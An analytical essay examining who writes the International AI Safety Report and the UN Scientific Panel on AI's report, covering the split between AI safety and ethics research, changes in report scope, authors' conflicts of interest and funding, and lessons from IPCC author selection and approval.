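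Engineers complain that ethics scholars' demands for justice or inclusion, even if right, don't give developers anything specific to change in a training run. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument. Ethics research could therefore be at a disadvantage in a report that devotes a whole chapter to ways of managing risks, many of them technical.

### How separate the two fields are

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the divide. They collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences, four on machine learning, five on language processing and three on ethics or trustworthy AI. They searched these for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias", and found 11,831 papers that matched at least one. After using a language model to discard those whose main subject was neither safety nor ethics, they had 6,442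 papers by 20,690 authors.

Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing the number of safety terms it matched by the total number of safety and ethics terms it matched. A paper with three safety terms and one ethics term would score 0.75. They called a paper "pure safety" if it scored 1, "pure ethics" if it scored 0 and "mixed" if it scored anything in between. They found 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and only 609 (9.5%) mixed papers. They classified authors the same way, using the combined scores of their papers, and limited the author network to the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

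Homophily is the tendency to associate with similar people, measured here as the share of co-authorship links that join two people from the same field. Suppose five links join two safety researchers, three join two ethics researchers and two cross between the fields. Homophily is then 80%, because eight of the ten links stay within a field. Seven links involve a safety researcher, and five of those stay within safety (71%). Five links involve an ethics researcher, and three of those stay within ethics (60%). The overall figure is higher than both because each crossing link lowers both fields' figures but counts only once in the total.

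In the real network, homophily was 83.1%. It was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The two fields are roughly equal in size, so homophily would be about 50% if people chose their co-authors at random, which means the separation is large.

Roytburg and Miller's conclusion that more than four in five collaborations stay within a camp may not apply to everyone. The three percentages fit together exactly if every author in the calculation belongs to one field or the other, but 51% of the authors with two or more papers were mixed. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have left the mixed authors out of this calculation or assigned each of them to a side, so their conclusion is safest as a description of the specialists. The 51% figure doesn't establish that half of all experienced researchers work across the divide, because a single stray term is enough to make an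 author mixed, and someone with ten papers has many chances to use one.

Roytburg and Miller's most striking claim, made in the abstract, is that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics research, but their results table counts authors. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. A few prolific people connect almost everyone in this network, whatever their field, so the finding is weak evidence that the links between safety and ethics are unusually fragile.

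A better test is the share of researcher pairs connected by a chain of five steps or fewer. This was 16.9% for safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random. But it was only 15.0% for pairs within ethics, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly farther from one another than from safety researchers. The apparent gap between the two camps may be partly due to ethics researchers being loosely organised.

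The labels are also debatable. "Deepfakes", "job automation" and "copyright" are on the ethics list, while "AI misuse" and "interpretability" are on the safety list. The International AI Safety Report covers fake content, jobs and misuse, so the lists would class it as mixed. In a check on papers whose field was already known, the keyword lists identified 91% of the safety papers but only 80% of the ethics papers. The study leaves out journals and books, where many lawyers, sociologists and philosophers publish, and it can't detect people who read and cite the other field without writing papers with its members. It also doesn't compare safety and ethics with other neighbouring fields, which may be just as separate.

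Even so, the 73.5% matters for anyone assembling a mixed author team. If a safety specialist recommended three co-authors at random from the two fields, there is about a 40% chance that all three would be from safety. An open call would help, but the ethics scholars whom a safety team can most easily find would still be those who already work with safety researchers, and they are probably the least likely to believe that concern about catastrophe is a distraction. A team could recruit several of them, gain expertise in fairness, and still have nobody who would make the ethics camp's main objection.

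### Ethics scholars in each edition

Ethics scholars have helped write the International AI Safety Report from the start. The table lists ten contributors whose research is largely about fairness, accountability, rights or social harms. It groups them by what they study, not by how likely they think a catastrophe is.

| Scholar | Known for work on | 2024 interim | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
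| Deborah Raji | Audits of AI systems | Writer | Writer | – |
| Hoda Heidari | Fairness in machine learning | Writer | Writer | – |
| Chinasa Okolo | AI in developing countries | Writer | Writer | – |
| Emma Strubell | Energy use of language models | – | Writer | – |
| Alondra Nelson | Technology and inequality | Senior adviser | Senior adviser | Senior adviser |
| Vidushi Marda | AI and human rights | Senior adviser | Senior adviser | Senior adviser |
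| Susan Leavy | Gender bias in AI | – | Senior adviser | Senior adviser |
| Atoosa Kasirzadeh | Philosophy and ethics of AI | – | – | Writer |
| Usman Gohar | Fairness in machine learning | – | – | Writer |
| Shalaleh Rismani | Safety engineering for social harms | – | – | Core writer |

By this count, ethics scholars were three of the 17 writers in 2024, four of 30 in 2025 and three of 33 in 2026. Their share halved, from 18% to 9%, but the numbers are so small that reclassifying one or two people would change these shares considerably. For example, Theodora Skeadas, who wrote for the first two editions while at Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises public testing of AI systems, could reasonably be counted as an ethics scholar.

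None of the four who left appears to have publicly explained why, and Bengio's team has given no reasons either. Heidari's seat on the UN panel is not an obvious explanation for her departure, because she got it only after the 2026 edition came out.

The three newcomers are good choices for a report on safety because their work connects fairness and safety research, but this also makes them unlikely to tell their colleagues that the whole subject of AI safety is a distraction. Rismani, one of the more senior writers, has studied whether safety engineering methods, such as those aircraft makers use to find hazards, can also identify social harms from AI. Kasirzadeh has written about how smaller harms could accumulate into a catastrophe, which both camps can study.

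As senior advisers, Nelson, Marda and Leavy can only comment on drafts. Leavy joined after Ireland's objection about human rights. The 2026 edition also had informal reviewers who study AI's social effects, including Abigail Jacobs and Roel Dobbe. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British data and AI research body, reviewed the consolidated draft.

A writer can influence how a report treats a subject. In *Examining the capabilities and risks of advanced AI systems*, Okolo (2024) describes her contribution to the interim edition, an analysis of bias and of how AI underrepresents non-Western languages and cultures. She explains that most of the text used to train language models is in English and reflects Western cultures, so the models do worse on questions about other societies. Bias can also compound for people in several disadvantaged groups, such as women of colour on low incomes.

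Coverage of the environment is a more suggestive case. The interim edition gave it about one page, and the January 2025 edition, the first with Strubell among the writers, gave it 11. The whole document had grown to roughly two and a half times its earlier length, which accounts for only a small part of the increase. Strubell probably had a role in the expansion, but this is a guess.

### Scope and authorship in 2026

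The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* dropped that section because its scope was narrower. In the January 2025 edition, the sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment took up 29 of about 95 pages on risks. Another nine pages covered the global divide in AI research and the concentration of the market in a few companies. These subjects also have no section of their own in the 2026 edition.

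Roytburg and Miller criticize "landmark international reports on AI safety" for largely neglecting bias and fairness, and cite the January 2025 edition. The criticism is unfair to that edition, which had eight pages on bias, only two fewer than on loss of control. It fits the 2026 edition much better, but they were writing before that edition came out.

The sections on catastrophic risks also shrank, from ten pages to eight for loss of control and from nine to seven for biological and chemical risks. But the risk chapter as a whole shrank far more, to about 52 pages, so loss of control's share of it rose from roughly 11% to 15%. A supporter of the distraction argument could fairly object that this made catastrophic risks more prominent, even with fewer pages.

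Some of the frontier risks that the 2026 edition covers are already causing harm. Bengio and colleagues kept non-consensual sexual imagery, for example, and describe it as well documented. The focus on the frontier doesn't explain why they dropped bias, because a company's newest and most capable model could also give worse medical advice to women than to men.

In The AI Policy Podcast's *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026), Stephen Clare, a lead writer, called the report's scope "quite narrow" and said it concentrated on systems with the most uncertainty and potentially very severe effects. Stephen Casper, another of the writers, added that the scope had no hard limit and that they constantly had to decide what to include.

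The host gave police facial recognition as an example of something outside the scope. Earlier editions excluded it too, because all three have been about general-purpose AI. Much of the best-known research on algorithmic discrimination concerns systems built for one job, such as matching faces, ranking job applicants or predicting crime. Even the broader 2025 edition was therefore a poor fit for much of what ethics scholars know.

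It is unclear whether the 2026 scope determined the choice of authors or the other way round. The separate planning phase suggests that the scope came first. The departures of Strubell and Okolo fit that order, but Raji's fits less well, because her expertise in auditing AI systems is relevant to the chapter on managing risks, which the team kept. The change of scope also does not explain why three other ethics scholars joined an edition without a section on bias.

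Authors may also have influenced the scope, but during planning, not as writers. Bengio's two advisers for that phase had led the previous edition with him, and none of the three specializes in fairness. Bengio writes in his foreword that the change followed "extensive consultation", so Nelson, Marda or Leavy may have had a say. If they did not, the people best placed to defend the section on bias had no part in the decision to drop it. Most plausibly, a small planning group set the scope, which then shaped recruitment. The dates of the writers' invitations would help settle this, but the team does not appear to have published them.

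On the day the edition came out, Bengio complained to Transformer that some dangers still get too little attention, such as companies using AI to build monopolies and politicians using it to strengthen their hold on power. Many ethics scholars would agree, and would add that his report had just dropped its section on market concentration.

### What the UN panel did with the missing subjects

The UN Scientific Panel, part of the stated reason for the narrower scope, offered little reassurance at the time. Planning for the 2026 edition ended before the General Assembly created the panel. Bengio's team was leaving these subjects to a body that had no members yet and no obligation to cover them.

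The panel's preliminary report, with about 36 pages of main text, is also much shorter than either full edition of the other series, so it covers every subject briefly. The table compares how the assessments cover the four missing subjects and, for contrast, loss of control.

| Subject | International AI Safety Report, 2025 | International AI Safety Report, 2026 | UN preliminary report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
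| Bias | 8 pages | No section | A few sentences, plus longer passages on language |
| Privacy | 5 pages | No section | Short items on surveillance and data collection |
| Environment | 11 pages | No section | One paragraph and an entry among the evidence gaps |
| Copyright | 5 pages | No section | Two passing mentions |
| Loss of control | 10 pages | 8 pages | One paragraph and scattered passages |

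Tucker and colleagues made the strongest criticism of this coverage in July 2026. They argued that the UN report emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk, while the harms and inequalities caused by existing systems "receive much thinner treatment". They thought these priorities mirrored the research agendas of some of the panel's most prominent members. They said they questioned the unexplained ranking of topics, not those members' integrity. They also found it unclear why the panel focused on the inadequacy of largely untested governance frameworks instead of building on rules already in operation, such as the EU AI Act and China's regulations on algorithms.

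The seven domains that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists do not support the first part of the criticism, because none of them is about catastrophic risk. The closest, on security, systems and the environment, takes up about two and a half of the 18 pages of findings by domain, and more than half of that is a case study of AI's ability to find software flaws. Two other domains, one on human rights, information and democracy and one on culture, autonomy and child safety, together take up about five and a half pages.

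Much of that space goes to people AI has already harmed. The panel cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images manipulated into sexual deepfakes. It also describes machine translation to and from Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

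But Tucker and colleagues are right that the panel treats the ethics camp's traditional subjects thinly. It says only that biased AI can lead to discrimination and that this often affects women, children and racial minorities. It describes no case of an algorithm treating people unfairly in hiring, policing or lending, and its paragraph on the environment gives no figures for energy or water use. As in the other series, general-purpose AI is the main topic. The panel mentions systems built for one task mostly for their benefits in medicine, education and farming, although such systems also caused many of the best-documented cases of discrimination. This supports the charge of thin treatment more than the panel's attention to catastrophe does.

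The claim about members' agendas is partly true, but it applies to far more topics than catastrophe. Ressa's subject, false information, takes up a chapter section and most of a domain. Sonia Livingstone studies children's lives online, and the report discusses children throughout. The panel's main source on neglected languages is a paper that another member, Anna Korhonen, co-wrote. A full-page explanation of why language models make things up comes from an article by Bernhard Schölkopf and a colleague. Experts know their own research best, so some of this was bound to happen when 40 people wrote a report so quickly.

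The panel's membership does not explain the gaps, however. Heidari works on fairness in machine learning, and Aleksandra Korolova, also a member, is known for research on privacy and on discrimination in online advertising. The panel therefore had experts on two of the subjects it covered least, so including ethics scholars evidently does not guarantee space for their subjects. Heidari and Korolova may have lost an argument about priorities, put their effort into other sections or agreed that bias could wait for a longer report. People outside the panel cannot tell which without the public account that Tucker and colleagues asked for.

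Other critics see a different bias in the same text. Salvaggio thought its definition of AI hid the people responsible for the technology. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, argues that the panel is too keen on spreading AI quickly through developing countries, which would make those countries more dependent on the companies whose power the panel warns about. He credits the panel with confronting that power more directly than earlier UN documents on AI governance did. He also argues that deciding what counts as a risk is a political choice, however carefully a panel weighs the evidence afterwards. If he is right, a broader group of authors could make that choice fairer but not purely scientific.

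The panel can still fill some of the gaps in its thematic briefs. Its examples of future topics include the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance, but not discrimination or copyright. The panel says the list is open-ended.

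## Authors' financial interests and institutional ties

Both assessments have rules about their authors' interests, but neither appears to have published a declaration for each author. Readers can find out where the authors work, but much less about what they own, who pays their employers, or whether any of them have recused themselves from a topic.

### What the rules require

The UK government's 2024 rules for the International AI Safety Report call for transparency about "the interests of those contributing to outputs". They don't define an interest, assign anyone to collect declarations, or mention recusal (stepping aside from work that affects one's own interests). The report's editions list contributors' affiliations. This partly meets the rule, since an affiliation is an interest, but the lists leave out shares, consultancies and grants.

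The United Nations more specifically requires members to disclose interests that could create a conflict. According to the United Nations report, members have also promised not to take instructions about their work from any government or other source. Peter Kahl, who writes about governance on Substack, examined the arrangements in November. He writes in *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) that the UN assessed declarations before nomination and agreed safeguards where necessary, including recusal. But the UN has not published the declarations, and it is unclear how many members, if any, have agreed to recuse themselves.

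A tie is any connection between an author and someone with a stake in the findings. It becomes a conflict of interest if it could bias the author's judgement, or appear to. Neither is evidence of influence, which would require showing that a passage was changed or left out because of the tie. Most of the public information about these authors concerns ties, and there appears to be no public evidence that an employer or donor changed the text of either assessment.

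### Company employees on the UN panel

Four of the 40 panel members have their main jobs at large US technology firms. According to their United Nations biographies, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, Joëlle Barral works at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel works at Meta, and Silvio Savarese is the chief scientist of Salesforce.

Tony Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, questions whether the panel can stay independent of large technology companies with these four on it. He writes that governments widely agreed on keeping the companies out of the panel's work, and that some of these companies have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their employees. An employee who remembers such a case might avoid embarrassing the company without being asked to.

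Oweke fears a bias towards commercial uses of AI and away from research on its effects on society. Salvaggio, by contrast, expects the industry to benefit from warnings of existential risk. He calls them "free advertising" because they publicise how powerful a company's products are. On his view, a company employee would have little reason to object to a frightening passage about superintelligence, but might still object to one about a product that is harming people now.

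The panel's September brief on the Hugging Face incident shows how hard it is to predict the direction of bias. The agents involved in the incident belonged to OpenAI. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, while Google DeepMind and Meta compete with it, so the members' employers had conflicting interests in how harshly the panel treated the company. Recusal clearly should have been considered, but the UN does not appear to have said whether any of the four worked on the brief.

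The case for including authors with ties to AI companies is that they know how companies build and test models, which outsiders often can't observe. Their involvement also did not prevent the preliminary report from criticising companies' control over safety testing.

Some other members' business interests have received less attention. Román Orús co-founded Multiverse Computing and is its chief science officer. Vukosi Marivate co-founded Lelapa AI, Piotr Sankowski co-founded MIM Solutions, and Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud. Their biographies don't state whether they own shares in these companies. A founder's shares can be worth far more than a salary but may not appear on a CV, which is a good reason to publish declarations of interests.

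Some members also have ties to governments. According to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, Ukraine had reservations about the Russian nominee because of a potential conflict of interest. The only Russian member is Andrei Neznamov, who chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission and works for Sberbank, a state-controlled bank. Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Japan is one of the panel's donors. Governments often ask leading scientists for advice, so such a role is a weak reason to doubt someone's work, but readers should be able to learn of it easily.

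The European Union has a stricter rule for the scientific panel that supports its AI Act. Its *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025) bars experts from being employees or contractors of an AI provider during their term if this could affect their independence. The four company employees would probably be ineligible. Bengio also sits on that panel, according to Kahl. The rule makes sense for experts who help to enforce a law against AI companies, but a body that summarises research may lose more in inside knowledge than it gains in independence.

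### Donors who worry about catastrophe

Ten of the 33 writers of the 2026 International AI Safety Report worked at AI safety or governance organisations. Some such organisations depend on donors who worry about catastrophic risk. Critics suspect these organisations of exaggerating the danger, because a nonprofit that found the risk small would weaken the case for its own grants.

This suspicion has become a political issue in the United States. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". Critics of the administration say the attack distracts from growing public concern about AI.

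Donors who worry about AI can also profit from it. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, describes this problem at Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. The foundation funds Redwood Research, a nonprofit that runs on a $36 million grant. OpenAI brought in Redwood and one other organisation to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Alexander Berger, the foundation's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list on the stock market. Stan concludes that the money available for independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth.

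The $40 billion is a projection for all American philanthropy, and AI safety would get only part of it. Stan also doesn't discuss who wrote either assessment. Still, the same problem would arise for any writer whose employer relies on donors who own shares in AI companies. The employer's mission would give the writer a reason to stress the danger, while its funding would give them a reason to soften criticism of those companies.

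A writer could satisfy both of these pressures by being alarming about the technology and gentle about the people who build it. Salvaggio accuses the UN panel of roughly this. But no panel member has a main post at an AI safety or governance organisation, so donor pressure is a poor explanation for the wording he dislikes, unless it reaches members through their other roles.

### LawZero and the British government

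Bengio has a role at LawZero, whose work is more valuable if the usual way of building AI agents is dangerous, so a critic could say that he benefits from warnings about loss of control. But LawZero would have no more to offer than anyone else if the evidence showed that nobody could make advanced AI safe.

LawZero also receives money from the government that commissioned the International AI Safety Report. Kahl describes two British awards to organisations that Bengio founded.

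The first was the £720,000 contract for Mila to supply researchers and writers. In April 2025 the government gave notice that it would award the contract without competition, and the first reason it listed was Mila's "unique relationship" with Bengio as Chair. The choice was practical because the researchers had to answer to him and Mila could employ them. Officials prepared a conflict of interest assessment, as procurement law requires. When a member of the House of Lords asked the government to publish the assessment or a summary, a minister replied that the law required only confirmation that officials had done one.

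The second award came from the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK AI Security Institute. Bengio joined its expert advisory board in July 2025. By February 2026 the fund had £27 million from government, industry and philanthropic partners. It was supporting 60 projects, including one that Bengio led at LawZero. LawZero can receive up to £697,756 over 21 months for staff and overheads. The grant goes to LawZero, and Kahl stresses that it is not a payment to Bengio.

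In October 2026 the government told the House of Lords that the advisory board had no role in choosing which projects to fund. This is an important safeguard, but advisers could still have helped set the fund's priorities before anyone applied. The government announced the board on the day the first call for proposals came out, so advisers could have done this only if it consulted them beforehand. The government did not answer the other parts of the Lords question, about what interests the advisers had declared and whether any had recused themselves.

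The AI Security Institute also supplied most of the Secretariat staff for the 2026 edition. Part of the British government was therefore helping to run the report while funding a nonprofit led by the report's Chair. A critic could reasonably worry that Bengio would be reluctant to publish findings the institute disliked. There is no public sign that this happened, and Kahl says he is raising questions for the institutions, not making an allegation against Bengio.

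His main complaint is that each institution examines only its own decision, such as whether to award a contract or a grant. None has shown that it considered how the roles interact. Bengio also chairs a group that advises the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and Britain cited his membership of a UN advisory body when it appointed him as Chair. Several institutions may have independently judged him the best candidate, or later ones may have relied on the judgement of earlier ones.

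Kahl wants each institution to consider an expert's other roles where they affect the job it is giving them, without a global supervisor of expert appointments. This would take little effort, and Britain could have done it in this case because it was involved in all three relevant arrangements.

### Companies as reviewers and sources

AI companies can comment on drafts of the International AI Safety Report, which raises the concern that they will try to soften warnings about their products or get more credit for their safeguards. Rivalry between the companies and review by civil society groups reduce this risk, and a company may also ask for a change because the draft is wrong. But the comments don't appear to be public, so readers can't tell a factual correction from lobbying.

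Companies probably have more influence through the evidence they produce. Tucker and colleagues point out that the UN panel warns against relying on developers to assess their own systems, yet bases many of its claims about AI's abilities on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. Their examples include benchmark scores and estimates of how quickly AI agents are becoming capable of longer tasks. They want the panel to explain how it corrects for this.

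Reliance on company data matters more than the four company employees because it affects every author, including those with no ties to industry. It is also harder to fix, because outsiders often can't test the most capable models properly, and an assessment that ignored company data would miss much of what is known about them. The authors could at least mark which findings depend on a developer's own tests and which ones someone else has reproduced.

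### The Byline Times investigation

On 25 September 2026, the British news outlet Byline Times published an investigation by Nafeez Ahmed, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*. Ahmed (2026) reported that the UN panel had "close ties to donors who financed the AI giants they have assessed", and named the companies as OpenAI and Anthropic. Two days earlier, Bengio had asked the Security Council to license frontier AI, as Stanciuc reported. Other news organisations don't appear to have followed up the investigation, and neither the UN nor panel members appear to have made a separate public statement about it.

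According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts." This may mean only that the UN made a routine confirmation that some members had declared interests, as its rules require, and that it had dealt with them. An admission that a conflict had affected the panel's work would be much more serious, but the headline alone does not establish that the UN made one.

A tie to a donor also doesn't show what the donor wants. Someone with money in Anthropic may hope for lenient treatment of the company, or may fear AI and want strict rules for everyone. For the money to affect a finding, a panel member would have to know or guess what the donor wanted and change the text accordingly, and the other members would have to accept the change. All of this could happen, but proving it would take more evidence than the tie itself.

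One of the panel's donors reportedly has a link to Anthropic. The acknowledgements in the United Nations report include the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of the philanthropic organisation created by eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. *The Guardian’s Funding Relationship With Liberal Group Omidyar*, an article by the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation, reports that Omidyar Network disclosed an investment in Anthropic in April 2024. The article accuses The Guardian of a conflict of interest and is not about the UN. It is unclear whether this investment is among the ties that Byline Times investigated.

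Omidyar Network has also given money to Tech Policy Press, which published Tucker and colleagues' criticism of the panel. An editor's note below their article discloses the grant, which evidently did not stop them from criticising the panel's reliance on the same donor.

### Five proposals for the UN panel

Tucker and colleagues, who work at the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden, object that naming donors is not enough. The UN report doesn't give the size of any donation, separate money from in-kind help, or describe any conditions. It also doesn't declare individual panel members' interests. These missing details matter more because the panel, as the Secretariat acknowledges, could not have done its work without the donors.

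They say that none of this is evidence of "capture", meaning control of the panel by the interests it is supposed to assess. But they find it awkward that a panel concerned about the concentration of AI power in rich countries and firms depends on three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth. They make five proposals:

1. **Method:** publish how the panel weighs evidence, chooses priorities and reaches conclusions when members disagree.
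2. **Records:** publish meeting summaries, evidence submissions and responses to expert feedback.
3. **Disagreement:** present competing scientific views and state how strong the evidence is for each.
4. **Interests and funding:** publish every member's declaration and the amount and conditions of every donation, and set up a standing committee on conflicts of interest with rules for recusal.
5. **Structure:** pool donations so that no government's money pays for a particular output, and separate the scientific work from the Secretariat.

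The panel could adopt the first three itself, while the other two depend on governments and the UN Secretariat. The fourth would do most to address the problems described here, because it provides both disclosure and somebody who can act on it. Publishing the size of the donations would be an easy start. The drawback of the second is that members may speak less freely if they expect their employers or governments to read a record of the discussion. Publishing responses to written comments, without attributing every remark made in a meeting, would avoid much of that.

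The critics also disclose their own interests, including Virginia Dignum's time on the UN advisory body and their laboratory's grants from the European Union and the Wallenberg Foundation. The EU money is relevant because they want the panel to build on the EU AI Act. Their disclosure does not mention that Dignum and Jason Tucker had also advised the UN on how to set up the panel, in *Submission to the United Nations to identify the terms of reference* (Dignum, Dignum and colleagues, 2025). The submission is public, and none of this makes their argument wrong, but the omission shows how easily a disclosure can leave out something relevant.

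### What other scientific bodies disclose

Tucker and colleagues compare the panel with three older institutions that rely on outside experts. The table adds the two AI assessments.

| Body | How it handles individual interests |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Searchable public database of each expert's disclosure form |
| World Health Organization | Disclosure of members' interests ahead of meetings and reports |
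| IPCC | Confidential disclosure, with review by a standing committee |
| UN Scientific Panel | Compulsory disclosure, with no public declarations |
| International AI Safety Report | Principle of transparency, with public affiliations |

The UN panel most closely resembles the IPCC, which also keeps declarations of interest confidential but, unlike the panel, has a standing committee to review them. The IPCC's member states also set its conflict-of-interest rules, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, whereas the UN panel's members have to help write their own.

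Tucker and colleagues prefer the European Medicines Agency's approach. A medicines regulator can often find an expert with no stake in the drug under review, but such experts are harder to find for an assessment of the whole AI industry, because so many of the people who understand the technology have worked for an AI company, taken money from one or founded one. Excluding everyone with a tie would remove too much expertise, so publishing the ties is better.

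Some good candidates may refuse to publish their finances, particularly for a part-time role. But secrecy also has drawbacks. The InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies, warns in its *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* that allegations of bias can undermine reports even by fully competent panels. If declarations had been public, readers of the Byline Times investigation could have checked whether members had already disclosed the ties it reported.

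## What climate assessments show, and proposals to choose authors differently

The IPCC has had nearly forty years to work out who should write a scientific assessment for governments, and has had two public disputes about its chair. Governments have far more control over its personnel and summaries than over those of either AI assessment.

### How the IPCC picks its chair and authors

Any member government of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) can nominate a candidate for chair. The election rules (IPCC, 2022) give each member country one vote in a secret ballot, and the winner needs more than half of the valid votes. Nominees must submit a CV, which the IPCC publishes, and a conflict-of-interest form. A chair normally serves one term, which lasts for one full assessment. In 2023 Jim Skea, who had co-chaired the working group on reducing emissions, beat candidates from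 Belgium, Brazil and South Africa, according to the Helmholtz Climate Initiative's *New leadership for the IPCC*.

Governments elect the IPCC's chair and the other 33 members of its Bureau, with a fixed number of seats for each region. The IPCC (2023) briefing on the election lists seven seats for Africa and eight for Europe. The Bureau members in charge of each working group then pick its authors, so the chair doesn't choose them alone.

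Many candidates must first be selected by their own government. Eco-Business' *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* explains that scientists apply to a national "focal point", often the environment ministry or the weather service, which sends some of the names on to the IPCC. Observer organisations can also nominate people, and the Bureau can add experts whose publications it knows. Authors can come from industry and nonprofits, according to the IPCC (2024) factsheet on selection. For the current assessment, IPCC (2025) announced 664 authors and review editors from 3,771 nominees, or about one in six. Just over half come from developing countries or economies in transition, and 46% are women.

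The IPCC (2013) procedures also require author teams to aim for a range of scientific, technical and socio-economic views, and the Bureau has to tell governments how far it succeeded. Organisers of AI assessments could usefully adopt both requirements. The UN Scientific Panel's published criteria don't mention candidates' views, and nobody has to check whether Bengio's team met its own rule about breadth of views. Views are harder to count than nationalities, however, and the IPCC's 2025 announcement gives figures for region and sex but not for views.

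Authors' nationalities are a poor measure of how varied their viewpoints are. In *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report*, Corbera and colleagues (2016) traced where contributors to the 2014 volume on reducing emissions had trained and which of them had written papers together. American and British institutions had trained many of them, and a small group regularly wrote together. Economists, engineers and natural scientists were central, while humanities scholars had almost no part. Corbera and colleagues concluded that recruiting from more countries may add fewer new viewpoints than people expect. The same could be true of the UN Scientific Panel, since several of its members from developing countries teach at American universities.

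Bjurström and Polk (2011), in *Physical and economic bias in climate change research*, classified sources instead of people. Among roughly 14,000 references in the IPCC's 2001 assessment, they found that natural science dominated, and that economics dominated the social science. Neither study shows that other authors would have written a different report. If economists published most of the research on the cost of cutting emissions, a sociologist reviewing it would also have to cite economists.

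### Approval line by line

Governments must agree on the outline of an IPCC report before anyone starts writing. Experts then review a first draft, and governments and experts review a second. Each chapter normally has two to four review editors, who help ensure it is balanced and complete. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, which neither AI assessment appears to do.

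Government delegates then go through the summary for policymakers line by line, usually for a week. *Governmental Approval* describes the process, based partly on De Pryck's own observations. The authors sit on a podium while delegates question a sentence. If a few countries remain unhappy with it, they form a "huddle" with the authors at the back of the room. If many are unhappy, they move to a separate meeting chaired by two delegates, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Agreed wording goes back to the full session. If the talks fail, the IPCC can record the disagreement in a footnote or the minutes, or governments can agree to delete the sentence.

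The authors also have some power, because changing a finding without their consent would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. De Pryck recounts how governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from a 2014 summary. The authors threatened to resign, and the two sides reached an agreement the next day.

Most government comments make the summary clearer, according to De Pryck, and approval makes it hard for countries to dispute the findings in later negotiations. But governments also protect their interests. In 2014 they fought over a graph of emissions by countries' income level and a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked, both of which were relevant to negotiations for the next climate treaty. Some authors complained that the result was a summary *by* policymakers. The United States approved the summary of a 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming but stated for the record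 that it did not endorse all the findings.

Governments "accept" the long chapters as a whole rather than editing them line by line, and the authors remain responsible for the content. Authors may still have to change a chapter afterward to match the summary that governments approved.

### Watson's defeat in 2002

Robert Watson, an atmospheric scientist who had worked in the Clinton administration, had led the IPCC since 1996 and spoke openly about fossil fuels and warming. In February 2001, weeks after George W. Bush became president, the oil company ExxonMobil sent the White House a memo that included the question "Can Watson be replaced now, at the request of the U.S.?", CBS News reported. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, published the memo in April 2002 with *Confidential Papers Show Exxon Hand in White House Move*.

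By then the United States had declined to renominate Watson. It backed Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian energy economist, who won by 76 votes to 49 on 19 April. According to Physics Today's *Watson Dumped from Climate Panel* (2002), most industrialised countries supported Watson, while Japan and developing countries joined the United States in wanting new leadership.

The effect of the oil industry's lobbying is unclear. The White House denied that it had any, according to a news report reposted by Global Policy Forum. In a House of Lords debate (Hansard 2002), a British minister said that companies had objected to Watson, but that he couldn't tell whether this was crucial to the White House's decision. He also refused to attribute the result entirely to the United States, since a clear majority had voted for a change. Dickson (2002) noted that many developing countries wanted one of their own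 specialists in the post.

At the last minute, Britain proposed that Watson and Pachauri share the job. Dickson reported that the United States rejected the idea, and Physics Today reported that India and other developing countries also disliked it. Twenty-three years later, the UN General Assembly adopted a similar pairing for its AI panel.

Watson's opponents replaced him with Pachauri, who was no less outspoken. Soon after the vote, Pachauri said he wanted everyone to understand "the full threat of climate change". Electing a chair by government vote gives the chair more legitimacy, but as this episode shows, it also lets a hostile government gather allies and remove someone whose message it dislikes. Bengio faced no such vote for the International AI Safety Report.

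### Pachauri and the 2010 review

Eight years later, Pachauri himself faced criticism over errors in the IPCC's 2007 assessment, including a claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, and over his work as an adviser and board member for energy companies. He replied that he had given away all the money he earned from that work. In March 2010 he and the UN Secretary-General asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of science academies, to review how the IPCC worked.

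Down To Earth's *IPCC in for change of climate* reports that the InterAcademy Council had no mandate to investigate the allegations against Pachauri, but found that the IPCC had no rigorous conflict-of-interest policy. The council wanted one that covered senior leaders, authors, review editors and the staff responsible for content. It also thought two six-year terms were too long for a chair, and that a new chair for each assessment would bring a fresh approach.

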